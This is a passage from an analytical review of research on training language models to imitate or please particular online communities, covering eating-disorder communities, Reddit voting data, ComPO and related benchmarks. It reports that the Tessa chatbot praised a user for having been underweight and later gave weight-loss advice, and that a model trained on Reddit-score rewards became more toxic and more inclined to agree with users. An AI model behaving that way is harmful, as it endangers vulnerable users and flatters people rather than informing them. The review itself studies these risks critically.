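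Sounding like a particular community is easier for a model than sounding human. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Even after they tuned the set-up, a classifier could pick out the models' replies 70–80% of the time, and emotional tone was among the most persistent signs that a model had written them. Fine-tuning either didn't help or made detection easier, while showing the model examples of a user's style helped a little. This is roughly the reverse of Chu and colleagues' ranking, though Pagan and colleagues were imitating individual users' replies rather than a community's posts. *Handle with CARE* (2026), which tested much newer models on 207 subreddits, found that simply naming the community did not consistently make simulated reactions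 more faithful.

### An eating-disorder questionnaire for models

Chu and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models questions from the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, which was designed for people. They asked each model each question 50 times and kept the most common answer. One of the screener's four criteria is the Weight Concerns Scale, which combines five answers into a score from 0 to 100. The other three are yes-or-no: whether weight matters more to the respondent than most other things in life, whether they are at least moderately afraid of gaining three pounds, and whether they report at least three of four weight-control behaviours, such as fasting.

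| Model's community | Weight concerns | Weight matters more than most things | Afraid of gaining 3 pounds | Three or more behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-ED | 45.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keto & Diet | 33.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight Loss Drugs | 16.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Body Image | 15.0 | No | No | No |
| Healthy Lifestyle & Weight Loss | 13.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-ED | 13.3 | No | No | No |

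The top and bottom of this ranking are as expected. Chu and colleagues also find the keto community's second place worrying, and suggest that the community may be a gateway to eating disorders. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) puts the threshold for high risk in people at 47, so even the Pro-ED model scores just below it.

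The individual answers are less convincing than the ranking because they are oddly mild for a community that shares fasting strategies. The Pro-ED model's most common answers were that it worried about its weight a little less than other people (25 points), was moderately afraid of gaining three pounds (50), had last dieted about six months ago (33.3), considered weight more important than most things (66.7) and sometimes felt fat (50). These scores average 45.

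The Keto & Diet model's most common answer was that it had never been on a diet, which scores 0. If it had been "I'm on a diet now", which scores 100, the model's total would have risen to 53.3, above both the Pro-ED model and the threshold for people. Across all six models, none of the 30 answers behind these scores went beyond the third option, although the questions had between four and seven options, ordered from mild to severe. The models may simply have favoured the early letters, which could be tested easily by reversing the order of the options.

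Two of the yes-or-no results also don't match the published answers. The Anti-ED model answered "moderately afraid", which should count as a yes. The Keto & Diet, Body Image and Healthy Lifestyle models gave identical answers about weight-control behaviours, but only Keto & Diet got a yes. The gap between Pro-ED and Anti-ED on the main scale is probably real, since the two models differ on four of the scale's five questions. The claim about keto has much weaker support, and a platform shouldn't act on it.

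Keeping only the most common answer also hides minorities. If 20 of a model's 50 answers indicated terror of gaining weight and the other 30 indicated no fear, the result would be "not afraid". In a community where most members are fine, the result could miss those who most need help.

### Fidelity to a community and benefit to it

Chu and colleagues treat harmful content as part of what the model should reproduce, so a model that wrote kinder tweets than the Pro-ED community does would score worse. This makes sense for a research instrument, but a high fidelity score is no evidence that the model would be good for anyone, because a faithful model of a harmful community reproduces its harmful beliefs.

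Learning from members' reactions would not necessarily fix this. Pro-ED communities offer belonging and empathy to people whom others stigmatise, but they also encourage starvation. Members may well approve of both, so a method that tracks approval more closely could make the model more harmful. This risk applies to the later method in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026). LLM judges preferred that method's output to that of plain fine-tuning in 54–58% of comparisons on eating-disorder text.

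It matters who reads the output. Chu and colleagues propose their models for studying communities and helping moderators find dangerous ones. A researcher who gets a tweet glorifying thinness from the Pro-ED model has learned something about the community. The team still names several risks, including that a platform might ban people because a model of their community failed a questionnaire. They want human moderators to check the models' decisions, and they release generated tweets only to researchers who make a detailed request. He and colleagues similarly recommend keeping such models in controlled settings.

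If the same model answered a community member's questions, its output would be advice. A member who asked whether to seek treatment would get whatever the community was most likely to post about treatment.

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, gave harmful replies even though nobody had trained it to imitate a pro-ED community. Its designers had written its replies in advance and wanted it to be encouraging. When Tessa asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, one answered that it was when they were underweight. Chan and colleagues report that Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence. The team found such cases by reviewing users' comments, which numbered more than 52,000, and replaced most of the automatic praise with neutral wording. Later, newly added AI features led Tessa to give weight-loss advice, according to Michigan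 Public (2023). The National Eating Disorders Association took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that the chatbot would replace its helpline staff (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). If a model were trained to imitate a pro-ED community, praise for being underweight would be a sign that the training had worked.

### Effervesce, a chatbot trained on one team's messages

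A harmless group's messages can also be poor training data. Skënderi, Laaksonen and Huhtamäki (2025), in *Team Conversational AI*, built Effervesce, a Slack chatbot that takes part in group discussions. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,608 messages from a seven-person research group. The model learned the group's style reasonably well, by the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Forty people then tried Effervesce in ten workshops while working on creative tasks in small groups.

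They complained that Effervesce spoke too often and for too long, sounded too cheerful for work, got people's names wrong and never criticised an idea. The training doesn't explain all of this. For example, the researchers had prompted the bot to be supportive, though also to be brief. The participants also came from other workplaces and from universities, so even a perfect imitation of the original seven might have seemed odd to them.

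The bot's most disruptive fault was talking too much. In the first workshops it answered every message, and some participants stopped joining in. The researchers then added a control that made it answer a random share of messages, 60% by default. The training data could not have taught it when to stay silent, because every example consisted of earlier messages and the message a member wrote next, so none showed a member choosing not to reply. Skënderi and colleagues suggest training the bot on messages from the team it will join. This should help with tone and names, but those messages wouldn't show it when to stay silent either.

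## ValueScope and VASTU: reading a community's values from its votes

Votes provide some information about approval that a community's posts lack. Reddit users can vote each comment up or down, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. ValueScope uses these scores to estimate how a subreddit's approval changes as comments become more formal, sarcastic or funny. VASTU tests whether a model can distinguish a subreddit's most popular comments from its less popular ones. A model that does this well could choose between draft replies or label preference pairs for DPO.

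### The Return Potential Model

*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the Return Potential Model, which the social psychologist Jay Jackson proposed in 1966. The model represents a norm as a curve, with how much of some behaviour a person shows on the horizontal axis and how much the group approves or disapproves on the vertical axis. In a weekly meeting, for example, a colleague who never jokes may get no reaction, one who makes a joke or two may please people, and one who makes twenty will annoy everybody.

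The curve peaks at the amount of the behaviour that the group likes best, called the point of maximum return. Jackson also distinguished a norm's intensity (how strongly members approve or disapprove) from its crystallization (how much they agree with each other). If approval along the whole curve outweighs disapproval, the group regulates the behaviour more by reward than by punishment.

Social scientists have usually studied such curves by asking people how they would react to different amounts of a behaviour. Park and colleagues estimated them from comments posted between 2019 and 2023 in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. They studied six traits: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

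### How ValueScope estimates a curve

ValueScope first scores how strongly each comment shows a trait, such as formality. The team had GPT-4 compare pairs of comments and choose the more formal one, then trained a small classifier on those choices and ran it on millions of further pairs. A comment with a formality score of 0.4 was rated more formal than 40% of the comments it was compared with. For length, the team counted characters instead. GPT-4's choices matched human annotators' choices 74% to 82% of the time, depending on the subreddits' topic.

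A correlation between formality and votes in real comments could be misleading, because formal comments may also be better informed or about different things. Some subreddits also offer little variation to learn from, since r/askscience is mostly serious and its parody, r/shittyaskscience, is mostly sarcastic. Park and colleagues therefore had Llama-3-8B rewrite 50,000 comments from each subreddit at five levels of each trait while keeping the meaning the same. Automatic filters then discarded a third of the rewrites.

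Nobody had voted on the rewrites, so the team trained another model for each subreddit to predict a comment's score from its text, the title of the post above it and the time of posting.

In an example from Park and colleagues, the comment "ty!" has a formality score of 0.2, and its rewrite, "thank you", scores 0.4. Given the same post and time for both, the vote predictor returns 2 for the original and 5 for the rewrite, so a 0.2 increase in formality goes with a 3-point increase in predicted approval. Averaging many such comparisons at each level of formality produces the curve.

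The method depends heavily on the vote predictor. Given two real comments from a subreddit, the predictor picked the higher-scoring one 73.9% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 62% with the comment text alone, 66% with the post title added, and 73.9% with the posting time added as well. A comment and its rewrite differ only in their text, so comparing them relies on the information the predictor uses least well.

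Annotators familiar with the subreddits thought that 71% of the rewrites could have appeared there, compared with 91% of the original comments. In the politics subreddits, they took only 13% of the rewrites for human writing. So if the predictor gives a very casual rewrite a low score, the reason may be that members dislike casual comments or that the rewrite sounds machine-written.

### What the curves showed

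In the politics subreddits, predicted approval barely changed between formal and neutral comments, then fell steeply as comments became casual. The finance subreddits all preferred humorous comments to serious ones, and r/wallstreetbets, known for profane jargon and aggressive trading, markedly disliked seriousness. Among the gender subreddits, r/askmen disapproved of toxic and rude comments more clearly than r/askwomen did.

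The result for humour in r/askscience is less clear. The main text of *VALUESCOPE* reports that members prefer serious comments, in line with the subreddit's ban on jokes. An appendix reports a significantly stronger preference for humour there than in the other two science subreddits, and suggests, perhaps correctly, that a joke that obeys the rules is usually a good comment. The team left out deleted comments, so the predictor's training data probably included few of the jokes that moderators had rejected. A chatbot that followed the appendix's curve would joke more, and the moderators would remove its comments.

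The same gap affects the finding that all 13 communities rely more on reward than on punishment. Removal is a subreddit's harshest sanction short of a ban, and it doesn't appear in the votes on comments that stayed up.

Park and colleagues also tracked the curves over time. In r/republican and r/democrats, approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. r/libertarian did not show this pattern. In 2021, dissatisfied members of r/wallstreetbets founded r/wallstreetbetsnew. The new subreddit's preferences moved towards those of r/stocks and r/pennystocks, with more approval for support and less for humour, while the original subreddit's moved the other way. An assistant fitted to r/wallstreetbets before the split would have been somewhat out of date afterwards.

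Jackson had expected norms to be unstable when members care about them but disagree. Park and colleagues tested this by using intensity in 2019–2020 to predict how much intensity changed by 2021–2023. It explained 4% to 27% of the variation, depending on the trait, and adding crystallization explained slightly more. But some relationship would have appeared even if no norm had changed, because they measured change as the early value minus the late one. Any random error that made the early value too high also made the later fall look larger.

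The comparison of people who post in several subreddits is more convincing. Those who wrote in both r/askscience and its parody were far more humorous and less polite in the parody, whereas members of r/wallstreetbets barely changed their style in r/wallstreetbetsnew. This shows that people adapt to where they are, but it is evidence only of a pattern in how they behave.

### VASTU's test and how it is scored

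Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, dropped the traits and asked how well different kinds of model can recognise what a community values. They used 15 subreddits, three each for gaming, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, most of the period in which Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected removed comments. From each subreddit, the team took 2,500 comments with scores above the 95th percentile, labelled HIGH, and 2,500 below the 70th, labelled LOW, for a total of 75,000. They left out the comments in between to make the two groups easier to separate.

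Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels also reflect timing, visibility and people following earlier votes. They excluded removed comments, so VASTU covers differences in approval among comments that moderators accepted.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen HIGH comment a larger score than a randomly chosen LOW one, with a tie counting as half. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which a comment counts as HIGH.

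| Model | Comment only | With subreddit description and parent comment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxicity score | 0.45 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, one per subreddit | 0.69 | – |
| ModernBERT, all subreddits together | 0.73 | – |
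| ModernBERT, one per subreddit | 0.74 | – |

The non-toxicity score ranks comments by how little hostile language they contain. Among comments that moderators left up, the popular ones were slightly more toxic than the rest, so a developer who assumed that a community prefers the most polite comments would predict popularity less accurately than by guessing at random.

ModernBERT did best, at 0.74. It is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers for classification rather than generating text. The small fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma language models also beat the much larger GPT-4o. Asking the prompted models to reason step by step didn't consistently help, and neither did giving them the subreddit's description. Giving them the parent comment, the one being replied to, helped more reliably.

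Goyal and colleagues conclude that recognising local preferences takes training on the community's own data, "not just better prompting". They also stress that models trained on one subreddit beat those trained on all 15. For ModernBERT, however, training a separate model for each subreddit added only 0.01, while results varied between subreddits with a standard deviation of 0.04. The pooled model had 15 times as much data, and it may have used a comment's subject to identify its subreddit.

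The features the models relied on are better evidence of local differences. Goyal and colleagues examined which features raised or lowered a simpler classifier's predictions. Polite, agreeing and supportive language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in the advice subreddits, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Talking about oneself raised a comment's predicted popularity in the advice subreddits but lowered it in science.

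### Where the prompted models went wrong

To find out why prompted models failed, the team read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes, ten from each subreddit, along with the model's written reasoning. They sorted the mistakes into six types.

GPT-4o often misjudged what a subreddit rewards, for example by dismissing an inside joke in a gaming community as irrelevant. It treated short or obvious comments as low effort even where members like them, penalized swearing that nobody there minds, and took jokes literally. In science and question-and-answer subreddits, it applied the wrong standard of evidence, sometimes accepting comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The sixth type of mistake was misjudging replies that made no sense without the rest of the thread. The test setup partly caused these mistakes, because the team took them from the version in which GPT-4o saw only the comment.

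In most of these mistakes, GPT-4o applied the same standard to every community, favoring comments that were careful, complete and clean. A chatbot that applied this standard would write the long, courteous replies that participants disliked in Effervesce. But GPT-4o's written reasoning may not be what produced its answers, and the team didn't check how often it used the same reasoning when it was right.

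Goyal and colleagues also report that models with a plain prompt missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued. They suggest that safety training makes the models confuse "desirable" with "sanitized". A simpler possible explanation is the wording of the prompt, which asked for a HIGH or LOW answer on whether a comment would be in the top 5% of upvotes. Half of the test comments were HIGH. A model that took the question literally and expected an ordinary mix of comments would answer HIGH about 5% of the time, so it would miss most of the HIGH comments even if it ranked the comments well.

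### How yes-or-no answers lower AUROC

The form of the answers also affects AUROC. ModernBERT gives each comment a graded score, whereas the prompted models gave only one of two answers. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, works out what AUROC measures in that case. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate, the share of HIGH comments that the model calls HIGH, and $s$ the true-negative rate, the share of LOW comments that it calls LOW. For a random HIGH and a random LOW comment, the model orders the pair correctly with probability $ts$. It ties by calling both HIGH with probability $t(1-s)$, and by calling both LOW with probability $(1-t)s$. Counting ties as half:

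$$\text{AUROC} = ts + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[t(1-s) + (1-t)s\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(t+s)$$

For a yes-or-no answer, then, AUROC is the average of the two rates. It measures performance at a single cut-off, so it loses the advantage of not having to choose one.

The formula and the published F1 scores together give a rough idea of how each model behaved. GPT-4o with a plain prompt had an AUROC of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.41, which implies that it missed about 71% of the HIGH comments and recognised about 87% of the LOW ones. GPT-5-mini's figures imply that it missed about 88% of the HIGH comments, so it is the only one of the three prompted models that fits the claim of over 80%. It labelled roughly 9% of all comments HIGH, which is not far from the 5% in the question.

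A cut-off that strict would lower any model's AUROC. A trained model with an AUROC of 0.74 would drop to about 0.56 if it had to answer yes or no and could label only 9% of comments HIGH, assuming its scores for HIGH and LOW comments form two bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's two rates would correspond to a graded AUROC of about 0.66, level with the fine-tuned small models. Its best result, 0.62 with the parent comment, would rise even more.

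The small models' results almost certainly come from graded scores as well. Gemma's AUROC of 0.65 and F1 of 0.42 can't both come from yes-or-no answers on a balanced test, because Gemma would have had to recognise more than 100% of the LOW comments. F1 doesn't settle the comparison either, because a program that always answered HIGH would get 0.67, more than any of the language models.

Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with HIGH defined as the top 10% and the top 1%, and the models ranked in the same order. The labels' cut-off therefore doesn't explain the gap, but the form of the answers might. They could test this by asking GPT-4o for a number from 0 to 100.

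The amount of data differed too. A ModernBERT model for one subreddit was trained on about 4,000 labelled comments. GPT-4o was given at most three, which raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.60. A prompt can hold hundreds of past comments with their scores, but VASTU didn't test how well that would work. Its results support only the narrower conclusion that a short prompt to these models is a poor substitute for training on thousands of examples.

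### Choosing between two comments

Showing a model two comments and asking which one got more votes avoids the cut-off. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 45 subreddits, using up to 100,000 pairs from each. GPT-4o was right 57.9% of the time and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 56.3%. A version of ValueScope's vote predictor trained on the same data reached 83.7%. *PrefPalette*'s own model, which adds information about 19 traits and values such as empathy and tradition, reached 84.9%.

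VASTU's prompt is therefore not the only reason for GPT-4o's weakness. The traits behind ValueScope's curves also explain little of the voting, since adding 19 of them improved the predictions by about one percentage point. In r/AskHistorians, longer answers do better, but the correlation between length and votes was only 0.12.

The trained models did much worse on newer comments. Li and colleagues trained them on data from 2022 and tested them on comments from January 2023. Their own model's score fell from 84.9% to 69.3%, and ValueScope's predictor fell from 83.7% to 68.0%. A similar predictor without the posting time fell from 80.9% to 56.2%, slightly below GPT-4o's score on the original test.

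Communities don't replace their norms in a month, so much of the accuracy on the 2022 data must have come from something less lasting, such as the topics and running jokes of particular weeks. The accuracy that remained in January seems to depend heavily on posting time, which affects how many people see a comment but doesn't indicate whether they approve of it. Goyal and colleagues didn't separate their training and test comments by date either, so ModernBERT's 0.74 may partly depend on the same kind of short-lived patterns. Training clearly helps a model predict votes from the period it was trained on, but there is much weaker evidence that it teaches the model a community's norms.

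### CommunityBench and newer models

VASTU used old comments and models that are now old too, such as GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5-mini, the small version of a 2025 model. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) used more recent material, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 subreddits and comments from December 2020 to September 2025. Lin and Wei prompted 17 models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1.

In the task closest to VASTU, a model read a profile of the subreddit, a post and about four comments, and had to pick the comment the community preferred. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did best at 40%, compared with 39% for GPT-4o, 37% for Grok-4 and 32% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering. Larger models generally did better within a family, but the newer Grok-4 was no better than GPT-4o.

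It is unclear how much models could improve on this. The correct answer depended on votes, and some of the difference between two comments' votes comes from timing and luck, which no model could infer from the text. Lin and Wei don't report how well members of these subreddits would do.

In another task, which looked much easier, a model saw a post, several comments and the share of approval each had received, and had to pick the matching community from a list of profiles. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, and it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the approval figures. It was recognising communities mainly by topic, which is a good reason to distrust any test of community norms that a model could pass that way.

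Lin and Wei also varied the information they gave the models about a subreddit. Raw conversation history worked best, followed by a summary of that history and then the subreddit's basic description. This is encouraging for retrieval, and it suggests that VASTU's three examples understate what prompting can do. It doesn't show that prompting matches training, because Lin and Wei didn't train a model and then test it on these tasks. *Handle with CARE* used much newer models, but it doesn't answer this question either, because its models wrote a comment on a news article instead of predicting votes.

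Accuracy also fell in subreddits with fewer subscribers. The training data of general-purpose models probably includes less text from these small communities, so the communities would gain the most from local training, but they also have the fewest votes to train on.

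## ComPO: training a model to answer for a named subreddit

In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) used votes to train a model that writes comments, whereas ValueScope and VASTU used them to train models that judge comments. They told the model which subreddit it was writing for, so that one model could answer the same question differently for r/Conservative and r/AskaLiberal without anyone having to spell out how the two communities differ. They call the method community preference optimization, or ComPO.

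### The change to DPO

ComPO adds one thing to DPO's preference pairs: the name of the subreddit whose members voted, as plain text in front of the question. If $r$ is that name, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log R(y_w)-\beta\log R(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad R(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid r,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid r,x)}$$

The only new symbol is $r$. In ordinary DPO, both probabilities in $R(y)$ depend only on the question $x$. Kumar and colleagues also put the subreddit's name before the question during the fine-tuning that precedes DPO, so the reference model's probabilities depend on the name too.

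The name comes with no description or rules, so the model has to learn what "r/Conservative" implies from the votes and from whatever it learned about the subreddit in its original training.

### One question, two communities

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical question about immigration. Someone asks in r/AskaLiberal and r/Conservative whether the country should admit more people, and the same two replies appear in each. Reply A argues for more visas and reply B for a stricter border. A gets more votes in r/AskaLiberal, and B gets more in r/Conservative.

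Let $z=\beta\log R(A)-\beta\log R(B)$, which starts at 0 and rises as training favours A. Without the label, the model gets one question with two contradictory pairs, and its average loss is $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(z)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-z)$. This is lowest at $z=0$, where it equals 0.693, the same as before training, so the pairs cancel out and the model learns nothing about which reply to give. With the label, the prompts differ, so $z$ can be 2 for r/AskaLiberal and −2 for r/Conservative, which lowers the average loss to 0.127.

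Communities seldom contribute equally, though. In Kumar and colleagues' data, r/AskaLiberal has 8,875 training pairs, about three times as many as r/Conservative's 2,937. If three quarters of the pairs favour A, the loss without the label is lowest where $\sigma(z)=0.75$, so $z=\log 3$. Kumar and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so $R(A)/R(B)$ at that point is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Real training stops far short of that, but it pushes the model towards giving A nearly every time rather than three times in four. A smaller community that disagrees with a larger one may therefore have almost no influence on a model trained without the label.

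Two subreddits rarely vote on the same pair of replies, so in practice their votes conflict on similar replies to similar questions. A model that isn't given the subreddit's name can also sometimes infer it from the question.

### Building pairs from votes

The dataset, ComPRed, comes from Reddit posts gathered in April 2023. It covers 187 subreddits: 71 on science, 63 on politics, 37 on gender and sexuality, 11 on finance and five on history. Its 1,371,271 training pairs are spread very unevenly, with 72,335 from r/personalfinance and 153 from r/askastronomy.

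Kumar and colleagues kept posts that ask a question and the comments that answer them directly. They dropped comments that were deleted or edited, that came from the person asking, or that contained links. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other. The rule against links is awkward for r/AskHistorians, where members expect sources, because it removes any answer that links to one.

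The harder problem is that early comments have more time to collect votes. Kumar and colleagues took their solution from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues released in 2023. Suppose a comment posted at 9 a.m. gets 40 points and one posted at noon gets 15. The first may have won only because it had a three-hour start, so they discard the pair. If the scores are reversed, the noon comment won despite its late start, so they mark it as preferred.

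Ethayarajh explains in a discussion thread, *Any Discussion in the original paper*, that the team first tried using every pair and treating the higher-scoring comment as the preferred one. Two language models could learn nothing useful from the text of those pairs. In all the pairs that were easiest to learn, a later comment outscored an earlier one.

ComPRed also requires the preferred comment to have at least twice the other comment's score, and includes at most five pairs from each thread so that a few busy threads don't dominate the dataset.

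### What the time rule misses

Besides having more time to collect votes, early comments can benefit from their position on the page. Reddit shows high-scoring comments near the top, where more people read them, and puts the older comment first when two are tied. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, Ye, Grogan and colleagues (2024) studied 3.16 million comments in 11 mental-health subreddits. They simulated votes arriving evenly and falling at random on whichever comments existed at the time. Early comments did well in the simulation but even better in reality, probably because of their position on the page. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) also reports that simple regressions underestimate the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9.

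The time rule deals with this fairly well, since a late comment usually has to overcome both less time to collect votes and a worse position. It doesn't deal with herding, where people vote for a comment because others already have. A late comment that happens to get a few quick votes can rise to the top and then keep collecting them. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (Liu, Wang and Lee, 2025) corrects for position and herding together, but its method requires the order in which people voted, and ComPRed has only final scores.

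Even those scores can hide how divided readers were. Lin and Wei point out that a comment with 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes has the same net score as one with 100 and 95. Small scores are also a problem. Reddit comments start at one point, so a single upvote could produce a score of 2 against 1, which satisfies the two-to-one rule. Kumar and colleagues don't list a minimum score among their filters, whereas the Stanford dataset required at least two points for each comment. According to *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015), slightly more than half of all Reddit comments had exactly one point.

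The rule also creates a bias, because the preferred comment in every pair is the later one. The first comment in a thread can therefore only serve as a rejected example, even if it was popular with everyone. A model could do well on these pairs partly by learning to sound like a late commenter. For example, it might write "I'm surprised nobody has mentioned this" under a question that nobody else has answered. The test pairs for Kumar and colleagues' reward models follow the same rule, so testing on them wouldn't reveal the problem.

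Jaech and colleagues controlled for time differently, by comparing ten consecutive comments from a short window in the same thread. This keeps early favourites in the data and reduces the effect of timing, but doesn't remove it. Predictions based on timing and thread structure still identified the top comment 22–31% of the time, compared with 15–19% for guessing. Adding information about the text and author helped in only four of six subreddits.

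### Results with GPT-4 as the judge

As a quick first check, Kumar and colleagues trained reward models to pick the preferred comment, with and without the subreddit's name. Including the name raised accuracy by between 0.1 points in science (66.1% to 66.2%) and 1.2 points in gender and sexuality (63.3% to 64.5%). The gain in history was 1.1 points, or about eight of the 714 test pairs.

The main experiment used Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with a separate version trained for each of the five domains. It compared ComPO with ordinary DPO and with two models that had only been fine-tuned, one with subreddit names and one without. GPT-4 then read two replies to the same question and chose the one it predicted would get more upvotes in the subreddit.

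| Domain | ComPO beats DPO | ComPO beats fine-tuning with names | DPO beats fine-tuning with names | Right name beats random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| History | 62.3% | 64.8% | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.2% | 54.0% |

ComPO beat DPO in every domain, but fine-tuning with subreddit names was only about as good as fine-tuning without them, except in history, where it won 55% of the time. Giving the model the subreddit's name did little unless the model also learned which replies were less preferred.

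The middle columns are harder to explain. ComPO and DPO did almost equally well against the fine-tuned model, so by that measure the label adds almost nothing. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption behind DPO, two models that beat a third equally often should tie when compared directly. GPT-4's choices between ComPO and DPO may have reflected differences that didn't matter when it compared either with a weaker model, but Kumar and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

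For the last column, Kumar and colleagues gave the ComPO model the name of a random subreddit from the same domain and compared its replies with those it wrote under the right name. The wrong name made the replies worse in all five domains, most of all in politics. In finance the right name won only 52.2% of the time, so most of ComPO's advantage over DPO there may have come from something other than information about the community. Some of the drop in quality may also be due to limited training on the wrong names, because a name drawn uniformly from the list would often belong to a small subreddit with few training pairs.

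GPT-4 also may not predict votes reliably, since even the later GPT-4o did only a little better than guessing in the *PrefPalette* tests. Kumar and colleagues also gave GPT-4 inconsistent instructions, asking in one place for the reply that would get more upvotes and in another for the best "quality and relevance".

Kumar and colleagues suspected that the subreddit's name is redundant when the question already reveals the subreddit, and they found a statistically significant but tiny effect in that direction. By their regression, if a classifier's confidence in the right subreddit dropped from 100% to 1%, a 50% chance of ComPO winning would rise to about 53%. That is a weak basis for their suggestion to send questions with a predictable subreddit to a larger general model and the rest to the community model.

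### Human judges who were often outsiders

Kumar and colleagues found it too difficult to recruit enough members of each subreddit as judges, so they hired Reddit users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and tried to match them to the community. Judges for r/AskWomen were women, for example, and those for r/Conservative described themselves as conservative. Of the judges, 58% said they used the subreddit at least occasionally, including 13% who used it daily. The other 42% were new to it. The researchers asked them to browse it for 5 to 10 minutes, noting the vote counts, and then guess which of two replies would get more votes.

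Across eight subreddits and 717 judgements, human judges chose ComPO's reply 46.5% of the time and DPO's 37.1%, with the rest ties. ComPO won most clearly in r/Conservative, by 50.6% to 27.6%. Results in the history subreddits were mixed, although ComPO had improved most there when GPT-4 was the judge.

Agreement between judges was modest, at 0.36 out of a possible 1, and this figure is somewhat inflated because Kumar and colleagues kept only the three judges who agreed most when more than three had judged a batch. Some of ComPO's lead may also be unrelated to fitting the community, since 14.2% of its replies were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one judge, compared with 18.8% of DPO's.

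Under the guidelines, judges who were unsure had to imagine the most typical member of the community and ask what that person would upvote. An outsider who does this will probably reward a stereotype. When someone in r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources, the DPO model's reply listed CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, while the ComPO model's reply listed *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three judges preferred ComPO's list. They may well have picked the reply that members would upvote, but a newcomer could have made the same choice knowing only the subreddit's name. Judges also had to treat factual errors as minor, which is a poor fit for r/AskHistorians. Posting replies in the subreddits, with members' permission, would have tested the method much more directly.

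### Reinforcement learning from Reddit scores

Scott and Roberts (2026) describe using the older two-stage method in *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback*, a FLAIRS conference paper. Their reward model predicts how well a reply will be received on Reddit. According to the abstract, humour and engagement improved, reasoning ability stayed similar, and toxicity and bias changed.

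The FLAIRS paper's abstract gives no figures, and *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, describes the paper as having "no execution or empirical evaluation". That description is hard to reconcile with the abstract, so the follow-up is the better evidence. Its reward model learned from about 400,000 comments in 14,000 communities. A comment counted as rewarding if it got at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. Scott and Roberts hid the subreddit's name and the posting time from the model because they wanted it to have good conversational judgement in general. Posting time still affects the scores, though, so a quick reply could count as rewarding mainly because more people saw it.

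They then trained six language models against these rewards, using either ordinary chatbot conversations or Reddit threads as prompts. Scores on a test of recognising humour rose slightly, from 0.498 to 0.514 for one small model trained on the chatbot conversations. All six models did worse on a test of resisting common misconceptions after training on the chatbot conversations. Scott and Roberts say the same happened with Reddit threads, but in their figures three of the six improved.

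They also tried adding the subreddit's name and the posting time to the reward model. This raised its AUROC for predicting Reddit scores from 0.750 to 0.772, but a language model trained against this reward model became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users than it was before any of this training. A second model gave mixed results.

ComPO uses the subreddit's name differently from Scott and Roberts, so their result may not count against it. ComPO gives the name to the model that writes, when someone wants an answer for that subreddit. Scott and Roberts gave it to the model that scores, while training a general assistant that had no particular community to write for. They didn't test whether a community's name helps a model write for that community. They also added the name and the time together, so the harm may have come from the time alone. Their result is still a good reason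 not to choose a reward model only by how well it predicts votes.

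## Density-guided response optimization: learning from what a community accepts

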